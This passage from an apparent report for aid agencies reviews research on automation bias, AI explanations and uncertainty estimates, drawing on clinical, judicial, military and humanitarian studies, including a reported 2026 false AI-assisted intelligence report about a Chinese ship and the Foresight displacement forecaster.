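Officials may also follow a model selectively, accepting outputs that match their expectations. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. But in the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

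The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but cannot be confirmed without a similar test from before the scandal, because these civil servants may never have shown the effect.

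In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations more when these agreed with their professional intuition. This habit protects against outputs that are obviously strange, but not against errors that the model and its users share. For example, if a hunger model has learned mainly from districts that aid workers visit often, staff who know the same districts will probably not notice its blind spots.

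### National security

The largest experiment on these questions tested the public rather than officials. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn recruited representative samples of adults in nine countries, 9,000 people in total. Participants had to identify military aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

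The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias was highest among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. The pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make staff more confident without making them better at spotting errors, though the experiment did not test any training.

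Professionals may respond differently from the public. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice if they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters in US national security relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. Most of the lay participants had not seen the algorithm fail, so their reliance on it is consistent with the work on algorithm aversion.

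*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, then called off the operation when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence.

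According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the error reportedly began when an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

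Most of this rests on people whom CNN did not name.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A false report led US forces to prepare an interception | Four unnamed people familiar with the episode |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship | Two of the four |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not determine this |
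| Three senators asked for an investigation | A public letter from the senators |

The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The senators' letter relies on public reports, so it does not confirm the story. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. The letter also mentions reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The senators asked inspectors general to examine both cases.

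If CNN's account is right, automation bias may explain only the analyst's behavior. Officers who received the finished report may not have known that a chatbot had produced its main finding. They were trusting a colleague and a format they had relied on before, so warning them about chatbots would have done little good. A label stating which findings came from AI, with links to the original intelligence, would have given them a reason and a way to check. People did eventually check, and the check worked, but by then military aircraft were reportedly in the air.

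### Four studies of clinicians

Clinicians in recent experiments more often ignored good AI advice than followed bad AI advice. Campagner and colleagues scored these two tendencies separately in their 2026 analysis of four medical studies. They describe the studies as covering 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, though the group sizes they give add up to 314 clinicians. The clinicians answered before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

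Their automation bias score compares two counts. The first, a, is how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The second, b, is how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. With N decisions in total,

automation bias = [a ÷ (N − a)] ÷ [b ÷ (N − b)]

A score well above 1 means that wrong advice usually misled people who had been right. The second score, for self-anchoring bias, uses the same formula, but a is how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice, and b is how often they accepted the correction. In the earlier invented example, Team B reviewed 100 damage labels. It gave up a right answer twice and kept one 12 times, so its automation bias score is (2 ÷ 98) ÷ (12 ÷ 88), or 0.15. It refused 8 corrections and accepted 12, so its self-anchoring score is 0.64.

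| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Bowel videos | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All four | | | 0.19 | 2.00 |

In every study, clinicians who had been right at first were much more likely to resist wrong advice than to follow it. The overall self-anchoring score of 2.00 means the odds of refusing a correction were twice the odds of accepting one. That figure mostly reflects the bowel videos, which accounted for about 12,000 of the decisions. The automation bias score for knee scans is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which the scores for specialists and sub-specialists range from 0.06 to 0.22, though all of these scores are far below 1.

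Campagner and colleagues conclude that the knee radiologists overlooked correct advice too often, and recommend a campaign to make them more aware of the technology's potential. However, the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, then in cases where they disagreed, the AI was right with a probability of

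(0.80 × 0.21) ÷ (0.80 × 0.21 + 0.20 × 0.79) ≈ 52%

A radiologist who always kept the first answer would have been only about one percentage point less accurate than one who always switched to the AI's answer. Persuading radiologists to switch more often would achieve very little without a way for them to tell which of the AI's answers were right.

People with more to gain from the advice used it more. Among clinicians reading heart traces, novices who saw only the AI's diagnosis changed their answers in about a quarter of cases, always to agree with the AI. Experts did so in fewer than one case in ten. Knee radiologists with low confidence refused fewer corrections than confident ones, with self-anchoring scores of 1.48 and 4.83 when the AI gave no explanation, though the first score is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 8.60).

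Clinicians anchor on a diagnosis once they have committed to it, which may explain much of their resistance to AI suggestions that come afterwards. Radiologists did much worse in an experiment that showed them the AI's suggestion from the start. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

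| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. The two sets of results can't show the effect of order alone, because the tasks also differed. Choosing a category for a breast scan leaves more room for doubt than deciding whether a knee has a lesion. Still, an institution worried about automation bias has good reason to ask professionals for their own answer before showing them the model's. This takes more time, and some people will then stick to their own mistakes.

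### How volunteers in Sudan check AI outputs

Direct evidence from humanitarian work is scarce, but *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* asked 89 members of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms how they check the output of tools such as ChatGPT. Of these, 49 had used generative AI in their relief work, 30 had not and 10 were unsure. About 71% agreed that its outputs usually needed verification, while only 42% agreed that the information was usually accurate and 49% that the tools understood local words, places and context.

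In the 15 interviews, held in August and September 2026, volunteers described how they checked AI outputs. One was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis centre without a measuring tape and did not expect to be able to return because of the fighting. He asked Google's Gemini to assess from photographs whether shadows would fall on the panels, then took the answer to the engineer responsible for the installation, who had already allowed for the problem. Another volunteer, who worked on finances, thought the amount of checking should depend on the stakes, and that financial figures needed checking down to the smallest fraction. In a third volunteer's team, the user, the wider team or another responsible person might review an output before anyone acted on it.

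Volunteers often checked together because no one person had everything the task required. One might have the internet connection, another knowledge of the area, and a third responsibility for the final document. Some information was not available online. Markets and exchange rates were so unstable that a project that cost $600 to $1,000 when a volunteer planned it could cost a different amount a week later. One health coordinator used AI to organise material but would not let it propose projects, because "AI does not know the actual situation".

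Volunteers turned to AI most when the fighting cut them off from doctors, engineers and colleagues, the people best able to check its answers. One volunteer described a hypothetical case in which a girl has a seizure, no doctor is nearby, and taking her to one would put her life at risk. Asking a chatbot may then be reasonable even for someone who distrusts it. Counting this as automation bias would be unfair, because the volunteer has nothing better to compare the answer with.

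This evidence comes from what people said they do, rather than from observation. The researchers invited participants to share their screens, but all except one declined for security and privacy reasons. Three participants who said they kept sensitive details out of AI tools also described work that seemed to involve uploading names, figures or original records, though it was unclear whether they had removed identifying information first. Volunteers may also have overstated how much they check. The survey also spread through personal contacts and is not representative of the network's more than 26,000 members.

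Donors' suspicion of AI also gave the volunteers a reason to use it less, regardless of its accuracy. One team wrote a funding proposal themselves and used AI only to organise it and make tables, but the donor suspected that AI had written the whole thing. If donors penalise any visible use of AI, teams have a reason to hide it, which makes errors harder to trace.

### Which conditions push people each way

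Expertise mostly protects people against wrong advice, as the mammography results show, but it can also lead them to ignore correct advice, as it did among national-security forecasters. It helps most when the expert has information about the case that the model lacks. Ninety per cent of the bail judges were experienced professionals who made worse decisions by overriding the algorithm, so seniority is a poor guide to who should be allowed to override it. An institution would do better to look at how each person's past overrides turned out.

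Heavy workloads make people more likely to accept a model's output. Romeo and Conti identify mental overload as a major obstacle to checking, and they found that requiring more effort to verify outputs made people less complacent about wrong recommendations. Their review covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants but excludes conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this subject. If an agency introduces a model to save time and then gives each analyst twice as many maps, the analysts may no longer have time to check the model's output.

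Poor feedback lets professionals keep relying on a model too much or too little. A judge who detains somebody against a model's recommendation never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble, so a habit of needless overrides can last a whole career. Staff who see a model's conspicuous failures but not its routine successes will tend to underrate it. Without any feedback, people may judge a model by how often it agrees with them, which favours models that share their mistakes.

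High stakes have a less predictable effect. They give people a reason to be careful, and research on algorithm aversion suggests that people are warier of algorithms when decisions are more serious. But an urgent threat also leaves less time for checking and makes waiting riskier. If CNN's sources are right, the suspected cargo was serious enough that an operation began before anyone had properly examined the evidence.

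Accountability can make people rely on a model more or less, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But if staff have to justify only their overrides, following the model is the safe choice. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the model. Requiring a signature on every output would not have the same effect, since people can sign without checking.

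### How far the findings carry over to aid agencies

The causes of these mistakes probably apply in aid agencies too, since tired people everywhere look for ways to save effort. But the error rates do not apply there, because a figure such as 20% accuracy under wrong advice depends on how hard the scans were to read and how plausible the wrong suggestions looked, and neither has an equivalent on a damage map.

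The biggest difference is what the user can see besides the model's output. Hotline workers in Allegheny County had the caller's account, and judges have the defendant in front of them. A field officer who visits a flooded village is in a similar position and can often tell that a map is wrong. A coordinator in the capital or a donor abroad usually cannot, so we can infer little about them from the encouraging results in child welfare. Agencies could help them spot errors by sending field reports with the map, especially reports that contradict it.

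Responsibility for aid decisions is also more divided than in most experiments, so each person who handles a decision may assume that somebody else has checked the output. The near-interception of the Chinese ship, if it happened as reported, is closer to this situation than any of the clinical studies. Local groups such as those in Sudan may have nobody to pass a doubtful output to.

Agencies could measure their own staff instead of borrowing figures from courts and hospitals. In a training exercise, an agency could insert known errors into maps or summaries, tell staff in advance that some outputs would be wrong, and count how many errors they caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. Staff expecting errors would be more alert than usual, so the results would be a best case. If they still missed most of the planted errors, the agency should not count on their review to catch real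 ones.

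## Do explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Reviewers might catch more of a model's errors if they could see why it gave each output, and researchers in explainable AI have built many tools for this purpose. But an explanation exposes an error only if it looks different from the explanation of a correct output. For example, it might show that a flood forecast relied on readings from a broken gauge. If right and wrong outputs come with equally convincing explanations, people may accept more of both.

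### Four explanations of one flood forecast

Suppose a model uses the rain forecast and the river level to estimate a 70% chance that a village will flood this week. Its average forecast over the villages and weeks in its training data is 20%. A feature-contribution explanation assigns each input a share of the 50-point difference.

SHAP, a popular method, uses the Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) describes the value as an input's marginal contribution, averaged over all possible subsets of the inputs. The calculation works as if the inputs were revealed to the model one at a time. For example, the model's average forecast might be 30% when only the village's rain has been revealed, and 40% when only the river level has.

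| Order of inputs | Points added by rain | Points added by river level |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, then river level | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| River level, then rain | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The explanation would credit 30 points to the river level and 20 to the rain. With n inputs, the calculation averages over all n! possible orders:

contribution of input i = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [v(earlier inputs and i) − v(earlier inputs)]

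Here v is the model's average forecast given only the inputs in brackets. The contributions always add up to the difference between the forecast being explained and the average forecast.

If the model also takes a satellite image as input, a heat map can colour the parts that affected the forecast most. One way to make one is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the forecast changes. If covering a bend in the river lowers the forecast from 70% to 45%, the bend appears in red. The map shows that the bend affected the forecast, but not whether the model responded to high water there or to the shadow of a cloud.

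A counterfactual describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. If an agency releases money when the forecast chance of a flood reaches 60%, the counterfactual might be that a river 30 centimetres lower would have kept the forecast below 60%. An official can then see how close the decision was.

Some explanations list similar past cases. For a flood forecast, the list might include three weeks with the same rain and river level as this week, two of which ended in floods. A local officer who knows that the town has since raised its embankment may discount those floods.

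Language models can also explain their outputs in ordinary prose. These explanations are the easiest to read, but they may not describe the calculation that produced the output.

### How an explanation can misdescribe the model

Feature contributions can change even when the forecast does not. Suppose the developer adds a second river gauge that always agrees with the first. It gives the model no new information, and the forecast stays at 70%. But the two gauges now share the credit, because whichever one is added second contributes nothing. Averaged over the six possible orders of adding the three inputs, each gauge gets 13.3 points and rain gets 23.3, so rain replaces the river level at the top of the list.

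Wan and colleagues warn that this effect can hide discrimination. If a model uses a protected characteristic such as ethnicity along with several inputs that depend on it, those inputs may receive so much of the credit that ethnicity ranks low on the list. They also note that the starting point, here 20%, is an average over the whole training set and may not match any real case. An officer in a river delta, where the usual risk is far above 20%, could easily misread what "30 points from the river level" means.

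Heat maps can also fail because they barely depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image models with random numbers, and some methods still produced much the same maps. These maps mostly trace the outlines in the image, so they can look sensible however badly the model works.

Readers may also mistake an accurate explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. If a model has learned that houses with tin roofs suffer more flood damage, a counterfactual explanation may correctly show that its damage estimate would fall if the roof were tiled, even though replacing the roof would not keep floodwater out.

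### Reasons that match the reader's own

Wan and colleagues tested whether explanations persuade people by matching their own views. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at a European public employment agency saw a model's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. They could keep or change the estimate, then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six inputs that contributed most to the estimate, while those at three other centres did not.

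The researchers inferred from the counsellors' decisions which seven characteristics influenced them most, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. Seeing the explanation raised confidence 0.28 points more when at least four of its reasons were on that list than when none were. When the comparison group included cases with up to two matches, the difference was only 0.03 points.

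The effect is therefore small. It is also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres but ran their main test on individual assessments. They measured how confident the counsellors were but not whether they were right. The finding still matters for aid, because a coordinator comparing two districts with the same predicted need may send help to the one whose explanation sounds more familiar.

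### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes, contrary to what researchers once hoped. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how much weight the model gave to each input, while others saw only its predictions. Seeing the weights helped people work out what the model would predict when it used few inputs, but it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

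The same year, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues tested whether people working with a model could be more accurate than either alone. They chose a model about as accurate as the participants, because people can improve just by following a model that is much better than they are. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered law-school admission questions. With the model's advice, some teams were more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right.

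Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested explanations on a decision with higher stakes. They asked 559 online workers to estimate how likely real defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Each worker assessed 30 defendants. One group saw only the defendant's profile, one also saw a model's risk score, and four saw the score with an explanation. The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each group had closed:

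gain = (group's score − unaided people's score) ÷ (model's score − unaided people's score)

| What workers saw besides the profile | Gain |
|---|---|
| Risk score only | 56% |
| Score and all inputs, ranked by contribution | 54% |
| Score and the strongest input in each direction | 47% |
| Score and three counterfactuals that could change any input | 45% |
| Score and three counterfactuals limited to age, prior convictions and seriousness of the charge | 38% |

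None of the explanations improved on the score alone, although most groups rated them moderately useful or better. However, when the model was wrong, workers who saw the unrestricted counterfactuals did significantly better than those who saw only the score. This could be luck, because even if no explanation works, four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. Some workers ignored the counterfactuals because the changes were too extreme, such as very high numbers of convictions.

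### Why accuracy can rise without better judgement

If a model is usually right, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people follow the model more often. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 buildings correctly, and reviewers accept 80% of its right labels and 50% of its wrong ones. They make 74 correct decisions, accepting 64 right labels and rejecting 10 wrong ones. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, they make 72 + 8 = 80. Accuracy rises by six points, but the reviewers are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones, and they accept two more wrong labels than before.

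In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. The experiment found no measurable difference between how explanations affected following right advice and how they affected following wrong advice, and no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. The gain could therefore have come from better judgement or from greater willingness to follow the AI.

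In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations that a language model wrote to be persuasive increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not improve average accuracy. People also took longer to respond, and their response times varied more, which would be a further drawback in an emergency.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and did not weigh its content. It also describes a study of brain imaging in which detailed, fluent reasons from the language model GPT-4 led readers to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong. If people respond to an explanation's fluency, better writing could make errors harder to catch.

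### What the pooled studies show

Results vary widely between experiments on explanations because their tasks and models differ. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller difference means that a random person with explanations would outscore a random person with the advice alone about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

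Even that small advantage may be an overestimate, because weaker studies reported larger effects.

| Studies comparing advice with and without explanations | Advantage of explanations, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| All except those at high risk | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |

Feature contributions, which Haag takes to include heat maps, had an effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could easily be due to chance, so an agency has no reason, based on this analysis, to prefer one type to another. Haag suggests that an explanation's value depends on how well it fits the task. For example, a counterfactual may help someone plan but only slow down someone who is sorting images quickly.

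The newest meta-analysis covers generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

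In an analysis they call exploratory, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people's gains over working alone were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. This looks more favourable than Haag's result, but it compares different studies, and the systems that gave explanations may have had other advantages. Haag's comparison of explained and unexplained advice is better evidence of what explanations do, though it covers mostly older kinds of AI.

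### Explanations that adapt to the user's trust

An explanation that makes people more likely to accept the model's answers could still be useful to someone who trusts the model too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) builds on this idea. Lay people with degrees answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered before and after seeing a simulated AI's advice, then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

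Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

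| Change compared with unexplained advice | Supporting reasons at low trust | Opposing reasons at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Under-reliance and over-reliance combined | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The much-quoted 38% is the largest reduction in any of the tests, and it applies only to cases where trust was low and the person had initially disagreed with the AI. Each group was small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors. Giving supporting reasons every time did not bring the same benefits, and it made the doctors less accurate.

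Part of the improvement may have come from making people stop and think rather than from the content of the reasons. A language model had written supporting reasons for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so the existence of a good argument was not evidence that the AI was right. Participants who saw supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without an explanation reduced over-reliance among people with high trust.

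The method also worked with a real language model, raising lay people's accuracy from 58% to 68% when their trust was low or high. But an agency would struggle to copy the method. Staff would have to keep rating their trust, because the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behaviour were unreliable. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which rarely happens in relief work. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a system that chooses its arguments according to how much someone trusts it could be used to manipulate them.

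### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is another way to make them think. The clinical studies suggested that this might protect people from wrong advice, but could not isolate the effect of order. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested that effect directly in *Not All Trust is the Same*. In their study, 298 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. About half saw the advice immediately, while the others had to answer first.

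The paper's abstract reports no evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance, but the full results show that it significantly increased over-reliance. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high when people answered first, whether or not the AI gave an explanation. The researchers suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to a second opinion.

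Spillner and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with contrary results. In one, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. In the other, answering first reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did. Their own result rests on only four wrong recommendations, and the participants had nothing at stake, so it doesn't prove that answering first is harmful. But an agency should no longer assume that it helps. Spillner and colleagues suggest collecting first answers when testing a system and possibly dropping the step in everyday use.

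Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in this experiment, but their effect on trust depended on whether participants answered first. Participants who saw explanations reported more trust when they had answered first (3.34 on a five-point scale) than when they had not (3.09). Those who saw no explanations reported about the same trust either way. Findings about explanations in one workflow may therefore not apply to another.

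### The case for explanations

Defenders of explanations reply that most experiments, like most research on reliance, test lay people on artificial tasks. An online worker who has never handled a bail case knows little that would help them check an explanation. Consistent with this, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

Typical experiments also give people little chance to learn how useful an explanation is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 problems and never told participants the right answers. The re-analysis compared people working with AI against either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better.

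| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | Combined performance minus that of the better one alone, in standard deviations | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answers | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Participants did not | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This fits the idea that people can use explanations only after learning which ones accompany errors. But only 24 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and no study compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that make this comparison. They also cite an argument that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the right answer.

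Explanations may also help experts judge their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals made predictions in their own field and could hand any of them to an AI. Explanations of the AI's general logic made their self-assessments more accurate, and they then delegated more often and more effectively. This suggests that explanations could be useful in training, before staff have to judge any particular output.

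However, expertise does not remove the problem. The job counsellors were experienced and were making real assessments, but matching reasons still affected their confidence. The doctors who always saw supporting reasons became less accurate.

Explanations have a stronger record in debugging, where a developer looks for faults in a model before anyone relies on it. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 machine-learning students trusted the model after seeing its predictions. Once they saw which parts of the images it had used, only three did. A developer of damage maps could similarly use a heat map to discover that the model was reacting to shadows. Debugging is easier than reviewing single outputs under pressure, because the developer has time, many examples and an idea of what a fault looks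 like.

Institutions also need explanations to justify decisions. A family that loses a place on an aid list may deserve a reason, even if it doesn't make anyone's decisions more accurate. If the explanation misdescribes the model, the family receives a false reason, so an explanation used to justify a decision must be more faithful to the model than one used only to persuade.

### What aid planners wanted from displacement forecasts

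The Danish Refugee Council and IBM dealt with these questions when they designed Foresight, which forecasts how many people conflict, poverty and other pressures will displace. In *Scenario-based XAI for humanitarian aid forecasting*, Andres, Wolf and colleagues (2020) identified three concerns among aid planners: showing causes, trust when data is poor, and balancing risks. In *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*, Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023) report that interviews with 13 field offices shaped the design. Staff wanted timely information that was backed by solid analysis and open about its limits. The team also found that people preferred to see errors as percentages rather than in more technical measures.

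Planners wanted to know what causes displacement because the right response depends on the cause. Food prices and militia attacks may drive the same number of people from a district, but each calls for different help. Feature contributions would show only which statistics had moved the forecast. Foresight therefore lets planners explore scenarios, such as how displacement would change if conflict rose by 5%.

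However, the scenario tool does not quite explain the main model's forecast. The main model had too little data to learn from, so it gave unreliable answers when the team altered its inputs. The team instead estimated the effect of each change with simpler models and applied the result to the main forecast. A planner who raises conflict by 5% therefore learns about the simpler model. For Myanmar, where data were especially thin, the estimate came from a group of 25 countries, so it should not be read as evidence about Myanmar itself.

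The team also built a diagram of how economic, political and social factors influence displacement. Experts first listed the plausible links, and the software could select only from those. This is a sensible way to make up for scarce data, but the diagram will tend to match what experts already believe, and it cannot reveal a cause that none of them thought of. Some causes are also missing from the data. For example, displaced people often said in interviews that they had left because others were leaving.

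Foresight did better than expert projections in nine of the 13 countries where Nair and colleagues could compare them. The researchers also reported that it tends to underestimate displacement and would have missed the flight of nearly a million Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017. For a planner in a country where violence is rising quickly, that warning may be more useful than a list of the forecast's inputs. None of the project's evaluations tested whether the explanations led to better plans, so the project is good evidence of what planners ask for but not of what helps them.

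### Which explanations help, and whom

Explanations are most likely to expose errors when readers can check them against something they know independently. A hydrologist who sees that a forecast depends on one gauge can find out whether that gauge is working. A field officer can judge whether a past flood cited in the explanation resembles the present one. A donor who sees the same explanation can check neither, and will probably just find the forecast more convincing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people less able to judge an answer were more likely to over-rely on the AI.

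The same paper describes an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question the AI's decision when a visual explanation conflicted with a written one. When both explanations were wrong in the same way, they reinforced each other. An agency that shows a heat map beside a written summary should therefore produce the two independently, because a summary that only describes the heat map will repeat its mistakes.

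When staff already trust a model highly, it is better to give them reasons it might be wrong than more reasons it is right. A damage map, for example, might be wrong because of thick cloud, an old image or a type of building that was rare in the training data. Feedback on past outputs would help staff learn which warnings to take seriously.

Agencies can test an explanation before adopting it by running a training exercise with planted errors and showing the explanation to only half the staff. If staff without the explanation accepted 80% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, while staff with it accepted 85% and 35%, the explanation would be worth adopting. If both rates were higher by the same amount among staff who saw the explanation, it would only have made them agree with the model more often.

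## How should a model's uncertainty be shown to someone who must act on it?

Someone deciding whether to send money or trucks often most needs to know how far a model's output might be from the truth. An uncertainty estimate shows this, while an explanation gives reasons to accept or reject the output. None of the geospatial foundation models that Young and colleagues rated came with uncertainty estimates. Even when a model provides them, the estimates can mislead people if they are wrong or misread.

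### Chance, lack of data and unfamiliar conditions

A flood forecast is uncertain partly because no model can predict a week ahead exactly where a storm will drop its rain. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that it comes from chance, and more training data would not remove it.

A forecast can also be uncertain because the model has learned from too little data, such as a few floods on small rivers. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. An agency can reduce it by installing gauges or sending a team to look at the river.

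Using a model outside its training conditions is an extreme case of lacking data. A damage model trained only on concrete buildings has no basis for assessing timber ones, but it will still give every timber house a label and a probability. That probability may look no different from those for concrete buildings, so this kind of uncertainty needs its own warning.

In *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, a guide to making maps from satellite data, Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) trace other errors to the images and to the labels a model learns from. For example, software may fail to remove a cloud from an image, and experts who label the same high-resolution images sometimes disagree in 30% of cases or more. Many methods estimate only the uncertainty from the model itself, so the true error can be larger than the map indicates.

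*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into chance (aleatoric) and lack of knowledge (epistemic) is too simple for machine learning. Researchers have used each term for several different quantities, and some have treated a model's uncertainty as if it measured accuracy, though a model can be very certain and wrong. A coordinator who sees "60% confidence" on a map should ask which sources of error the figure covers and whether anyone has compared it with real outcomes.

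### Checking whether stated probabilities come true

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, floods follow about 30% of its 30% forecasts, 70% of its 70% forecasts and so on. One flood cannot show whether a 30% forecast was right, so an evaluator has to collect many forecasts, group them by stated probability and count the floods in each group. The table does this for an invented model that has made 360 forecasts for several districts.

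| Stated chance of a flood | Forecasts | Floods that followed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 30% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 50% | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

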